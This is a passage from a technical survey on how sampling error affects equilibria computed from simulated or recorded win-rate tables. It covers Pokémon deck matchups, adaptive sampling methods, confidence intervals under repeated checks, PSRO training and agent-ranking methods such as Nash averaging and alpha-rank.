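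With recorded games, the analyst cannot get more, but can choose the mixtures using one part of the record and test them on the rest. This leaves less data for each step. The bootstrap uses all the data for both steps, but the limit it gives is only approximate.

### Fourteen Pokémon decks

Ramos and Soria's study of Pokémon card tournaments shows how much an equilibrium can depend on sampling error, even when many cells of the payoff table have hundreds of games. The table covers the 14 most popular decks. The most played deck, Dragapult, has zero weight in the equilibria they compute.

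They found these mixtures with a Python program, then checked them with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Lean confirmed, using exact fractions, that no deck does better against them. Of the 14 bugs that Lean caught during development, 11 were matchup percentages copied wrongly from the source.

The proof concerns only the table as entered, so it would be just as valid if the payoff for Gholdengo against Dragapult came from 20 games instead of 2,067. Ramos and Soria used statistics, outside Lean, to study whether the true win probabilities have a similar equilibrium. They drew a random value for every cell from its 95 per cent Wilson interval, solved the new table and repeated this 10,000 times.

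| Deck | Original weight | Range in 95% of redrawn tables | Tables with non-zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raging Bolt | 28.7% | 1.8% to 32.6% | 98.3% |
| Mega Absol | 13.0% | 0% to 32.9% | 97.3% |
| Grimmsnarl | 37.8% | 0% to 48.4% | 96.5% |
| Charizard Noctowl | 11.1% | 0% to 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Alakazam | 6.0% | 0% to 20.4% | 64.3% |
| Gardevoir | 3.5% | 0% to 18.9% | 42.2% |
| Gholdengo | 0% | 0% to 34.5% | 40.5% |
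| Dragapult | 0% | 0% to 12.2% | 22.1% |

The first three decks almost always had some weight, but the amount varied widely. The exact set of decks in the original solution recurred in only 2.1 per cent of the tables. This is a strict test, because all 14 decks must match the original solution in being included or excluded. If each deck independently matched 76 per cent of the time, all 14 would match in about 2 per cent of tables. Dragapult had zero weight in 77.9 per cent of the tables.

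Ramos and Soria at one point call this last figure a "bootstrap exclusion rate", but drawing from Wilson intervals is not a bootstrap. A bootstrap would redraw the recorded wins, losses and ties, and would fill each cell and its mirror image from the same redrawn games. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values without assigning them probabilities, so the analyst has to supply some. If all values in the interval are equally likely, the draws have a standard deviation about 13 per cent larger than the standard error, but they never fall outside the interval. About one bootstrap draw in 20 would, which is four or five of the 91 matchups between different decks in a typical redrawn table. These differences have opposite effects on the spread, so it is hard to tell whether a real bootstrap would exclude Dragapult more or less often.

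Redrawing the tables also does not by itself measure how much a player would lose by using the computed mixture. Many different sets of decks might do almost equally well. The regret bootstrap would estimate this loss by keeping the original mixture fixed and finding the best reply to it in every redrawn table.

### How secure is Dragapult's exclusion?

Ramos and Soria's second argument for excluding Dragapult uses the constant-sum table they get by averaging each cell with its mirror image. This table's only symmetric equilibrium mixes seven decks. Dragapult wins 45.96 per cent against this mixture, 4.04 percentage points below the game's value of 50 per cent.

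If the error in every cell is at most ε, Dragapult's payoff and the value of the game each change by at most ε. Dragapult therefore cannot enter an equilibrium while ε is below half the 4.04-point gap between them, or about 2.0 percentage points. Ramos and Soria express win rates per thousand, so this margin appears as about 20. They describe it as comfortably larger than the sampling error in the cells, which they give as 1.8 to 9 percentage points. But in percentage points the margin is 2.0, which barely exceeds the smallest cell error and is less than a quarter of the largest.

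That comparison is too harsh on their conclusion, because it allows every cell to be wrong by the full amount in the most harmful direction. Dragapult's payoff against the mixture is a weighted average of seven cells, and independent errors partly cancel in an average. The value of this table is exactly 50 per cent by construction, so it has no sampling error. With the mixture held fixed, the 95 per cent margin for Dragapult's payoff is:

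√(sum over the seven decks of (weight × cell margin)²)

The largest weights are 34.3 per cent for Grimmsnarl and 29.4 per cent for Raging Bolt. If all seven cells had margins of 9 points, the formula would give 4.4 points, slightly more than Dragapult's shortfall of 4.04. With margins of 1.8 points, it would give 0.9. The real figure is probably nearer the lower end, since the most popular deck has many recorded games. If Dragapult met each deck in proportion to that deck's popularity, its 2,067 games against Gholdengo would imply between about 580 and 1,060 games in each of the other six cells. The formula would then give a margin of about 1.6 points, well below the 4.04-point shortfall.

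Dragapult still had some weight in 22.1 per cent of the redrawn tables, because errors in the other matchups change the mixture it faces. In the averaged table, Dragapult wins about 66 per cent of its games against Charizard Noctowl, whose weight ranged up to 31 per cent in the redraws. If Charizard Noctowl's share of the seven-deck mixture rose from 10 to 31 per cent and the other six decks' shares shrank in proportion, Dragapult would win 50.6 per cent against the new mixture. The data are therefore strong evidence that Dragapult is a poor reply to the computed mixture, but weaker evidence that it has no weight in the true equilibrium.

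## Deciding which matchups to simulate next

When an equilibrium is too uncertain to rely on, the analyst can run more games. Dividing them equally among the cells is simple, but most may go to cells that can't change the answer. In the earlier ten-by-ten example, 64 of the 100 cells had no effect on the regret of the computed equilibrium.

Nobody knows beforehand which cells matter. Suppose the running example has a third row, which wins 20 per cent of games against either column. Twenty games in each cell would usually show that the row is not worth playing, and a thousand more would only make the estimates of its win rates more precise.

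Now suppose that row 3 wins 60 per cent against either column, which makes it the best row. The analyst simulates ten games of row 3 against each column. About one time in eight, it wins nine or fewer of the 20 and so looks worse than the other two rows, which earn 50 per cent in equilibrium. If the analyst then simulates only the strategies in the current equilibrium, they will never return to row 3, and the regret will still be 0.10 after a million more games in the other four cells. With a good sampling rule, the analyst would soon stop simulating row 3 in the first case but return to it in the second.

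### The value of the next game

Walsh, Parkes and Das (2004), in *Choosing Samples to Compute Heuristic-Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, chose simulations by their expected benefit. They studied auctions, where running the simulator can take far more computation than solving the resulting table. For each combination of strategies, their rule generates many possible results of simulating it further. It then solves the table updated with each result and calculates how much less error the new solution would have than the old one. The error is the sum of all the gains players could make by switching strategies. Simulating a combination further is therefore useful only if it might change the equilibrium.

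This calculation was too slow for large games, so Walsh and colleagues also tried a shortcut called the expected confirmational value of information. It keeps the current equilibrium fixed and picks the combination whose results should reduce that equilibrium's error most. In early experiments, both versions reduced the error faster than naive sampling.

The shortcut has a serious flaw, which Jordan and colleagues exposed by simplifying the original calculation. In the simplified form, the two rules rank the possible samples in opposite orders. Suppose the current equilibrium is worth 50 per cent to the row side, and two rows lie outside it:

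- Row A has an estimated win rate of 49 per cent against the column side's mixture, with a standard error of 1 point.
- Row B has an estimated win rate of 45 per cent, with a standard error of 10 points.

Learning a row's exact payoff would reveal an average regret of about 0.0008 for row A and 0.020 for row B. The original rule samples row B because the equilibrium is more likely to fail there. The shortcut samples row A because the result will probably leave the equilibrium looking sound, so it can keep sampling safe combinations and never leave a bad solution.

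Neither calculation puts a limit on the regret of the final answer. In practice the analyst stops when the budget runs out.

### Searching for a pair with low regret

Minimum-regret-first search, which Jordan and colleagues proposed, assumes that one evaluation gives a cell's exact payoff. For each pair of pure strategies evaluated so far, the search records the largest gain it has found from switching, which is a lower bound on the pair's regret. It then selects the pair with the lowest recorded gain, evaluates one more switch from it, and updates the records. Once the search has evaluated every switch from a pair, the recorded gain is the pair's exact regret. Confirming one pair in a ten-by-ten table requires evaluating all 19 cells in its row and column.

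In random games with five players and ten strategies each, the search confirmed a pure equilibrium after evaluating 37 per cent of all combinations on average. An older method, which repeatedly moves to the best reply, needed 42 per cent. The new search also confirmed combinations with low regret much earlier, which is useful when an approximate equilibrium is good enough.

However, it considers only pure strategies. In the two-by-two example, it would settle on row 2 and column 2, a pair with a regret of 0.10, even though the mixed equilibrium has zero regret.

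With noisy payoffs, the analyst can run a fixed number of games per evaluation and treat the average as exact. Jordan and colleagues disliked this compromise because a few games are enough to rule out some combinations. They proposed information-gain search, which estimates each combination's probability of having the lowest regret. It then samples the combination whose results should most change these probabilities for its neighbours, the combinations one switch away. When the budget runs out, it returns the most probable candidate, again with no guarantee.

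They compared the methods on a version of the supply-chain game with 35 combinations of strategies, adding artificial noise to known payoffs. With noise at about the simulator's real level, information-gain search did better than the confirmational shortcut, and minimum-regret-first search with 30 samples per combination did worse than both for most budgets. With noise nearly three times as large, the shortcut did worst and the other two did about equally well. These results come from one small game, so they are stronger evidence against the shortcut than in favor of either of the other methods.

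### Sampling in rounds and dropping strategies

Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, combined selective sampling with a guarantee. Their method, progressive sampling with pruning, works in rounds:

1. Run the same number of new games in every remaining cell.
2. Calculate a margin ε that covers the errors in all those cells at once.
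3. Drop any strategy that trails another by at least 2ε against everything the opponent might still play. Repeat until no strategy meets this test.
4. Stop if ε has reached its target. Otherwise, double the number of games and start another round.

The threshold is 2ε because each of the two estimates could be wrong by ε. The analyst divides the allowed failure probability among the rounds. At the chosen confidence level, the 2ε-equilibria of the final table include every true equilibrium.

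In the example with a third row that wins 20 per cent of its games, suppose the analyst plans rounds of 100, 200, 400 and 800 games per cell. With a total failure probability of 5 per cent, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 9.3 points in the third round. Row 3 trails row 2 by 25 points against one column and 35 against the other, so the analyst will very probably drop it by then. The analyst will keep rows 1 and 2 however many games are simulated, because each is better against one of the columns. In total, the analyst saves 1,600 games by leaving row 3's two cells out of the last round.

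Pruning saves more samples in larger tables, which have more matchups to drop. In tests on zero-sum games with 30 strategies per side, the method used 16.9 million samples, compared with 28.4 million for a single round of equal sampling. With five strategies per side, it used 940,000 instead of 540,000, because pruning saved fewer samples than the early rounds used. It reached a tighter margin in both cases. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues also found that pruning barely helped in the game Grab the Dollar. Many pairs of strategies in that game have identical payoffs, so few strategies are clearly worse than others.

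The 2020 paper used a more aggressive test for analysts who want only pure equilibria. It drops a cell when some player would gain more than 2ε by leaving it. Mishra and colleagues found a counterexample to part of the test's guarantee. An exact pure equilibrium of the final table is still an approximate equilibrium of the true game, but an approximate pure equilibrium of the table may not be. This gap is serious because many games have no exact pure equilibrium. Mishra and colleagues repaired the test by making it stricter, and devised another version that also covers mixed equilibria. When they combined these tests with a rule that stops sampling any cell already measured accurately enough, some games needed up to 50 per cent fewer simulations than with that rule alone.

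All these methods need many simulations. In experiments by Lanier and colleagues on 21-by-21 tables, the version for mixed equilibria dropped nothing until it had run 100 times as many simulations as it takes to fill the table once.

### Bounding the regret of one candidate

An analyst who already has a candidate equilibrium has the narrower task of estimating its regret. The bandit algorithm of Jecmen and colleagues keeps an estimate and a margin of error for the gain from each possible switch. At every step, it picks the switch with the highest upper limit and simulates the pure strategy that would do most to narrow that switch's margin.

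In the running example, the equilibrium mixture plays row 1 a third of the time and row 2 two thirds. The gain from switching to a third row is:

payoff of row 3 − ⅓ × payoff of row 1 − ⅔ × payoff of row 2

The most efficient split is proportional to the sizes of these coefficients, so half the games should go to row 3, a third to row 2 and a sixth to row 1. If single games are equally noisy for all three rows, this split reaches the same precision as an equal split with 14 per cent fewer games.

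The algorithm stops when the interval around the largest gain is narrower than a width the analyst chose, and the interval then contains the true regret with the stated probability. The algorithm doesn't need to identify the best switch, because when two switches are nearly equal, the regret is almost the same whichever is better. Telling them apart could take an enormous number of games. Jecmen and colleagues found that methods designed to identify the best option needed many more samples to reach the same interval width.

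They also applied the algorithm to published equilibria of a simulated stock market, where it needed fewer samples than the two simpler rules they tried. Profits in that simulator vary widely, so they set profits below the 25th percentile to 0 and those above the 75th to 1. The resulting interval is for regret in these clipped payoffs, which may differ from regret in actual profits.

### How many games any rule needs

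Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) note in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* that, for some games, the number of samples must grow in proportion to 1/ε² under any rule for choosing matchups, where ε is the permitted error. They also show that many natural games need far fewer samples, closer to 1/ε, but only for one of two possible goals.

The easier goal is to find mixtures that earn close to the game's value when they meet each other. The harder one is to find mixtures with low regret. In a two-by-two game with a mixed equilibrium (x*, y*), the payoff when the sides play x and y is:

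value + D(x − x*)(y − y*)

D is the same combination of the four cells as before, a − b − c + d, and equals 0.30 in the running example. After N games per cell, each mixture has an error typically proportional to 1/√N. The payoff depends on the product of the two errors, which shrinks like 1/N. The row side's regret depends on the column side's error alone, multiplied by a factor that doesn't shrink, so regret falls only like 1/√N.

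For the easier goal, Maiti and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is, apart from constants and logarithms:

min{1/ε², max{1/Δ², 1/(ε|D|)}}

Δ, which is 0.10 in the example, is the smallest payoff difference when either side switches between pure strategies. The 1/Δ² term reflects the number of simulations needed to establish that the equilibrium is mixed. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 333, while 1/ε² is 10,000. If a game has several equilibria, Δ is zero and the worst-case figure applies.

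This reduction does not apply when an analyst wants low regret. For a fixed game with a mixed equilibrium, the lower bound again grows like 1/ε², although a factor that depends on the payoffs can make it smaller. The coin-tossing players in the first section met the easier goal exactly but still had a regret of 0.025.

For the easier goal, Maiti and colleagues also prove that no sampling scheme beats equal sampling of a two-by-two table by more than logarithmic factors. With more rows, the analyst must also find out which ones the equilibrium uses. Selective sampling therefore helps most in tables with many strategies that the equilibrium leaves out. Their paper leaves open a full theory for tables with more than two columns.

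### Learning while playing

Players who learn a game by playing it for real aim instead to lose as little as possible while they learn. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, analysed one simple way to do this. In each round, the learner draws a random payoff table that is plausible given the results so far, solves it, and plays the resulting equilibrium for both sides. The authors add up, over T rounds, how much each side could gain by switching strategies. If the game has a unique equilibrium, the expected total grows at most like √T, and at most like log T if that equilibrium is pure.

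They also give the exact constant for large T. If each side's equilibrium mixes two strategies evenly and a single result has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total is about 2.26√T. Over 10,000 rounds, that comes to about 226, or 0.023 per round.

Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, considers a single learner who faces an arbitrary opponent and sees the opponent's choices. After T rounds, the learner's total shortfall below the game's value is at most log²(eT) times a constant that depends on the game. This bound is only about 3.5 times as large after a million rounds as after a thousand.

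Neither result certifies an equilibrium. A player who is penalized for every defeat has good reason to avoid weak strategies, so the payoffs of those strategies stay uncertain. In Zhang's setting, the opponent may never play a certain column, which doesn't hurt the learner but leaves its payoffs unknown. An analyst loses nothing when a simulated strategy is beaten, and needs to simulate enough games with unattractive strategies to show that switching to them wouldn't raise a player's payoff. The constants in both results also depend on the true payoffs, so the analyst can't use them to decide when to stop.

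### Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling

Sometimes each cell takes so much computation that the analyst can simulate only a few per cent of the table. Lanier and colleagues designed Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling for this case. It predicts most payoffs with a model and simulates the cells where a wrong prediction would probably harm the equilibrium analysis most.

The model needs a numerical description of each strategy, such as the average and spread of its actions in 32 test situations. Three small neural networks, each trained on a different bootstrap sample of the cells simulated so far, learn to predict a cell's payoffs from the descriptions of its two strategies. Their average prediction fills each empty cell, and their disagreement measures how uncertain that prediction is. Until eight cells are available, a simpler model with row and column effects replaces the networks.

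To choose the next cell, the method draws 32 random versions of the table. Each version contains 80 per cent of the strategies and takes its unsimulated payoffs at random from around the predictions. The method solves every version, averages each side's mixtures, and blends the averages with an even mixture in the ratio three to one. A cell's score is:

blended weight of its row × blended weight of its column × uncertainty of its payoff

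This follows from the opponent-weighted bound on regret, in which each error is weighted by the probability that the opponent plays the strategy concerned. Averaging before multiplying changes the scores when the 32 solutions disagree. For example, if one solution pairs row 1 with column 1 and another pairs row 2 with column 2, the cells for row 1 against column 2 and row 2 against column 1 also get substantial scores.

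In a ten-by-ten table, a strategy with an average weight of 0.5 has a blended weight of 0.4, and one that no solution uses has 0.025. Consider two empty cells:

- Two popular strategies meet, and the uncertainty is 0.05. The score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.008.
- An unused row meets a popular column, and the uncertainty is 0.30. The score is 0.025 × 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.003.

The method simulates the first cell, though only simulating the second could show that a player would gain by switching to the unused row. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives too little weight to cells like the second.

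Partly for this reason, the method picks a cell at random 15 per cent of the time, regardless of the scores. They prove that some randomness is necessary. Without it, a rule that relies only on the descriptions and past results may, on a limited budget, never simulate one of several weak strategies with identical descriptions. If that strategy were replaced with a much stronger one that had the same description, the rule would have the same information, make the same choices, and miss the strong strategy. Random selection gives every cell some chance of being simulated. In their experiments, random choices made little difference and sometimes did slight harm, but none of the test games contained a strong strategy with the same description as weak ones.

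The main experiments ran for twelve rounds, and each round added new strategies to the table until each side had fourteen. The budget for each round was 5 per cent of the table. Of the two artificial games, one gave every strategy a hidden quality that determined its payoffs, and the other was a version of Colonel Blotto. The results table shows the average regret at the end of 16 repetitions.

| Method | Hidden-quality game | Blotto |
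|---|---|---|
| Random cells, one flat value elsewhere | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Random cells, learned predictions elsewhere | 0.058 | 0.162 |
| Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Every cell simulated | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The first three rows show that, in both games, the learned predictions account for 62 per cent of the improvement and the score for the other 38 per cent. Simulating every cell took about three times as many runs. The results were clearly better in Blotto, but the difference in the other game was not statistically significant.

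Much of this success comes from reusing results from earlier rounds. In the first round of the hidden-quality game, when it had no earlier results to reuse, the method's regret was 0.262, compared with 0.180 for minimum-regret-first search. Lanier and colleagues also report that minimum-regret-first search does better at low budgets when the set of strategies is fixed, as it is for an analyst filling a single table from scratch.

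They then tried the method on tables from three simulators of network defence, in which most cells already had payoffs:

- In a six-by-six table with 11 empty cells, one new cell was enough to reach the lowest regret that any method achieved. Choosing cells at random worked almost as well with the same predictions, so the score contributed little.
- In a seven-by-seven table with 13 empty cells, one new cell was enough with the score, but random choice needed four. The neural networks had predicted the missing payoffs worse than a plain average would, so the researchers used the simpler row-and-column model throughout.
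- In another six-by-six table, the noise was larger than the differences between payoffs. All the methods that could afford to simulate new cells did about equally well.

The basic method stops when the budget runs out. Lanier and colleagues also describe a stopping rule that removes the dependence on predictions. The analyst solves the table, simulates every empty cell in the rows and columns that the equilibrium uses, and solves it again, repeating until none of those cells are empty. This takes at most 20 rounds for a ten-by-ten table. Any remaining regret comes only from sampling noise and solver error, and the analyst can reduce the noise by running more games in those same cells.

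### The bias from dropping unlucky cells

When early results decide how many games a cell gets, its win rate is a biased estimate. Suppose a cell has a true win probability of 0.5, and the analyst simulates a second game only if the first is a win. The expected win rate is then 0.375, the same as the average for the players who quit a new strategy after losing their first game with it. Dividing total wins by total games across those many players removed the bias, but the same fix can't help here because a single cell's win rate is already its total wins divided by its total games.

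More realistic rules have smaller biases of the same kind. If the analyst drops an even matchup after three or fewer wins in the first ten games, and otherwise plays 100 games in total, the observed win rate averages 46.3 per cent. Most of the error comes from the dropped matchups, which average 26 per cent, while the others average 50.5 per cent. Playing 90 more games dilutes a lucky start, but a matchup dropped after an unlucky start has no later games to dilute it.

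One remedy is to use some games to decide which cells to continue and fresh games to estimate their payoffs. Progressive sampling with pruning does this, since it replaces old estimates with new ones in every round. The bias remains in the cells the analyst dropped. Before excluding a strategy for good, it is worth testing it in a fixed number of new games against the opponent's final mixture.

### Intervals that allow repeated checks

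Ordinary confidence intervals fail in a similar way. A 95 per cent interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value if the analyst computes it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the analyst computes it ten times, at equally spaced sample sizes, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19 per cent. If the analyst keeps checking after every game without end, at least one interval is certain to miss.

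Bootstrap stopping rules add games until the bootstrap limit on regret falls below a target. They have this problem too, as the earlier test with 90 per cent coverage suggested. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues point out that bootstrap methods have no immediate theoretical guarantee.

An anytime-valid interval allows for every check the analyst might make. A simple way to build one is to divide the failure probability d among the checks, giving the k-th check a share of d/(k(k + 1)). However many checks there are, these shares never add up to more than d. With Hoeffding's bound, the margin at the k-th check, after N games, is:

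√(ln(2k(k + 1)/d)/(2N))

The table gives margins in percentage points for one cell, with d = 0.05. The normal approximation assumes an even matchup.

| Games so far | Single check, normal approximation | Single check, Hoeffding | Checks at 100, 200, 400 and so on | Check after every game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±13.6 | ±14.8 | ±25.4 |
| 800 | ±3.5 | ±4.8 | ±6.5 | ±10.3 |
| 6,400 | ±1.2 | ±1.7 | ±2.5 | ±4.1 |

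Checking only when the number of games has doubled requires far fewer checks than checking after every game. To cover a whole table, the analyst also divides d by the number of cells.

More refined bounds allow a check after every game, with a margin that widens very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of games. They give narrower intervals in the long run, but not always in practice. Jecmen and colleagues compared one with Hoeffding's bound, with the failure probability for Hoeffding's bound divided among all possible checks, and Hoeffding's bound gave narrower intervals.

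These intervals stay valid whatever the analyst's reason for stopping, but they don't correct the estimated win rate. If the analyst checks after every game, three wins in ten give an interval from 0 to 95 per cent, so a strategy excluded early with that record could still be the best in the table.

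## Growing strategy pools and ranking agents from estimated win rates

Every method described so far starts from a fixed list of strategies. When nobody knows which strategies belong on the list, a program can generate them, using the payoff table to decide what to train next. Researchers also use tables of win rates to rank competing programs. In both cases, errors in the equilibrium carry over into later steps of the procedure.

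### Training against the current equilibrium

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is a program's complete rule for choosing moves, so each policy is a strategy. The procedure starts with one policy per side, which moves at random, and repeats these steps:

1. Simulate every new pairing of policies and enter the average results in the payoff table.
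2. Solve the table to get a mixture for each side.
3. Train a new policy for each side to do as well as possible against the opponent's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the pool.

Because the opponent's mixture stays fixed during training, each side faces a single-player problem. Lanctot and colleagues solve it with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

With k policies per side, the payoff table has k² cells, and adding one policy to each side creates 2k + 1 more. Going from 10 to 11 policies adds 21 cells, and going from 100 to 101 adds 201. At the 2,580 games per cell calculated earlier, keeping every cell of a 100-by-100 table within five percentage points takes 25.8 million games. If the game is symmetric and both sides share one pool, 12 million are enough.

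In practice, tables often have far fewer games. The three-by-three Leduc hold'em table that Tuyls and colleagues analysed came from the first few rounds of PSRO and had 100 samples per cell. In its equilibrium, player 1 always uses a policy that loses 2.26 chips per game, and the next best policy would lose 2.71. If the results of individual games had a standard deviation of five chips, the standard error of that difference would be 0.71. The two policies would then appear in the wrong order about one time in four, in which case player 2's next policy would train against the wrong opponent.

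### How a wrong equilibrium misdirects training

The two-by-two example shows what such a mistake can cost. In the sample with 60, 40, 51 and 49 wins, the computed equilibrium has the column side always playing column 2, although the true equilibrium mixes the columns evenly. Suppose the row side's training could find either of two new policies, with these true win probabilities:

| | Against column 1 | Against column 2 | Against the even mixture |
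|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialist** | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| **All-rounder** | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Training against column 2 alone favours the specialist, which leaves the value of the true game at 0.50. Training against the correct mixture would have found the all-rounder and raised the value to 0.56.

The next round corrects this. Once the table includes accurate results for the specialist, the column side would lose too often by always playing column 2, so its computed probability of playing column 1 rises to 0.40. Against that mixture the all-rounder wins 56 per cent of games and the specialist just under 50, so training now finds the all-rounder, one round later than it would have without the error.

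Mistakes can correct themselves in this way because each new policy trains against the opponent's actual policies in the simulator, and the table only determines how often it meets each one. But the bad estimate, 51 wins where 45 were expected, stays in the table and can distort later rounds too. The analyst can limit this by running more games in the old cells that matter to the current equilibrium. Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, from the previous section, chooses cells in a growing table like this one.

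### Stopping too early or too late

A natural time to stop adding policies is when a newly trained one no longer beats the current mixture. Suppose the game is symmetric, so its value is a 50 per cent win rate, and the analyst tests each new policy in 100 games and stops unless it wins more than half.

A policy that truly wins 53 per cent of its games will fail this test 31 per cent of the time. One failure ends the search, so the risk of stopping too early accumulates over the rounds. If five such improvements remained, the search would miss at least one of them 84 per cent of the time. Noise can also keep the search going too long, since a policy no better than the current mixture passes the test 46 per cent of the time.

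With 1,000 test games, the better policy fails only 3 per cent of the time, but the useless one still passes 49 per cent of the time, so the analyst also needs to raise the win rate required to pass. Requiring 51.5 per cent over about 3,000 games brings both error rates to 5 per cent.

Even a perfectly measured failure is ambiguous. It may mean that no better policy exists, or that the training failed to find one.

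### Measuring the progress of a pool

Step 2 of PSRO allows different rules for choosing the mixture. Using an equilibrium gives double oracle, and mixing evenly over all the policies trained so far gives fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues worried that a policy trained against an exact equilibrium would fit that one opponent too closely. One of their alternatives, projected replicator dynamics, searches for an equilibrium but keeps some probability on every policy.

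Studies usually compare such rules by regret in the full game, which counts the gains from switching to any possible policy, including those outside the pool. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, found that earlier studies often measured each method's regret using that method's own mixture. They show how this can mislead with a small symmetric game, in which the row side's payoffs are:

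| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Both methods start with A and then add C, the best reply to A, so their pools are identical. Double oracle's mixture is C alone, and each side could gain 2 by switching to B. Fictitious play's mixture is half A and half C, and either side could gain at most 1.5. Fictitious play therefore looks better because its regret is lower. Its next round of training produces C again, which adds nothing new to the pool but changes the mixture to one third A and two thirds C, lowering the regret to 1.37. Meanwhile, double oracle has found B, which is the equilibrium.

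Wang and colleagues therefore recommend judging every pool by the same rule. Ideally, that rule picks the mixture of the pool's strategies with the lowest regret in the full game. This lowest regret never rises as the pool grows, and it reaches zero exactly when the pool contains an equilibrium. Finding this mixture is usually too hard, so they suggest trying several rules and using whichever gives the lowest regret overall. In Leduc hold'em, projected replicator dynamics seemed far better than double oracle when each method used its own mixture, but only slightly better when both used the mixture from projected replicator dynamics.

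In large games, nobody can compute the exact best reply needed to calculate full-game regret. Researchers often pool the policies from all the methods under comparison and search only that pool for profitable switches. The resulting estimate can understate the regret but never overstate it, and it may understate one method's regret more than another's. In a poker test by Wang and colleagues, fictitious play had the higher true regret but the lower estimated regret.

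Wang and colleagues explicitly leave sampling error out of their analysis. If the regrets were noisy, the analyst would need one set of games to choose the rule and another to compare the pools.

### Nash averaging

A ranking of agents by average win rate depends on which opponents are in the table. Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time. All three have the same average. Adding an exact copy of C moves B into first place because B now has two easy opponents.

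*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging to remove this dependence. The method treats the table as a game in which each side picks an agent and the payoff is the log-odds of winning. If the game has several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's score is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture. In the example, A and B each get a third of the weight, C and its copy share the remaining third, and every agent scores zero.

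All agents with positive weight tie for first place, because strategies in an equilibrium's support earn equal payoffs. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, human players tied with the best programs.

Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that if every estimated log-odds is within ε of the truth, the computed mixture has a true regret of at most ε. This is half the usual 2ε bound because only the alternative strategy's payoff can be wrong. A mixture playing against itself has a payoff of zero in both the true and the estimated table.

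But log-odds are hard to estimate in lopsided matchups. With 100 games, their standard error is about 0.2 at a win probability of 50 per cent and 1.0 at 99 per cent. A perfect record gives infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to shrink the win rate first. With a uniform prior, 10 wins out of 10 become log-odds of 2.4 and 100 out of 100 become 4.6, so the payoff depends heavily on how many games the analyst ran.

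The scores can also jump. In the critical case of an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, agent 1 beats agent 2 and agent 2 beats agent 3, each with probability 82 per cent, while agents 1 and 3 are evenly matched. If agent 3 comes out slightly ahead of agent 1 in the sample, the three form a cycle and all score zero. If agent 1 comes out slightly ahead, it gets all the weight. Agent 2's score then falls to −1.5, which corresponds to winning 18 per cent of games, although none of its own results have changed.

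### An AlphaGo cycle built on 39 games

Tuyls and colleagues found a cycle in the published AlphaGo results between the commercial Go program Zen and two reduced versions of AlphaGo. One version used only the value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used only the policy network, which proposes moves. The published 95 per cent intervals match those the Wilson formula gives for the following numbers of games.

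| Matchup | Win rate | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 52% to 84% | 27 |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 65% to 100% | 7 |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 23% to 88% | 5 |

With these win rates as payoffs, the equilibrium gives the value version a weight of 62.5 per cent, Zen 25 per cent and the policy version 12.5 per cent. But Zen beat the value version by three games to two. If one of those three wins had been a loss, the value version would have beaten both rivals and received all the weight. With a uniform prior on each win probability, the chance that the cycle is real is about 64 per cent.

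Balduzzi and colleagues use the same cycle to show the limits of Elo ratings, which favour the wrong program in two of the three matchups. In one of these, Elo gives the value version a 58 per cent chance of beating Zen. Five games are far too few to show that this prediction is wrong.

The policy version's seven straight wins over Zen are also surprising, because it won only 8 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone, a program with almost the same rating. Luck is an unlikely explanation, so either Zen had a particular weakness or the published entry is wrong.

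### Why alpha-rank is sensitive to near-ties

Nash averaging applies only to two-sided zero-sum games. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, introduced a ranking method, alpha-rank, that works for any number of players and doesn't require an equilibrium. It imagines players who keep switching strategies, one player at a time, and ranks each combination of strategies by the share of time they spend there in the long run. The chance of a particular switch is:

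η × (1 − e^(−αg))/(1 − e^(−αmg))

Here g is the switching player's gain, η is one divided by the number of possible switches, and m is the size of an imagined population in which the new strategy must spread. The parameter α sets how strongly players respond to gains. As α grows without limit, the chance of a switch approaches η for any gain and zero for any loss, and is η/m for an exact tie. The ranking then depends only on the sign of each payoff difference, so a gain of 0.001 counts as much as a gain of 0.5.

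In the true two-by-two example, one side always gains by moving to the next cell in the cycle, so each cell gets a quarter of the weight. In the sample with 60, 40, 51 and 49 wins, one comparison has the wrong sign, so neither side appears to gain by leaving row 2 and column 2, and that cell gets all the weight. If the two win probabilities in that comparison differed by 0.1 percentage points instead of ten, the sign would be wrong 44 per cent of the time even with 10,000 games per cell.

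Such errors matter less when the agents differ clearly in strength. Omidshafiei and colleagues compared 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at successive stages of training. At each stage, alpha-rank and the equilibrium used in Nash averaging both gave weight only to the most recent versions.

### Ranking ten soccer agents

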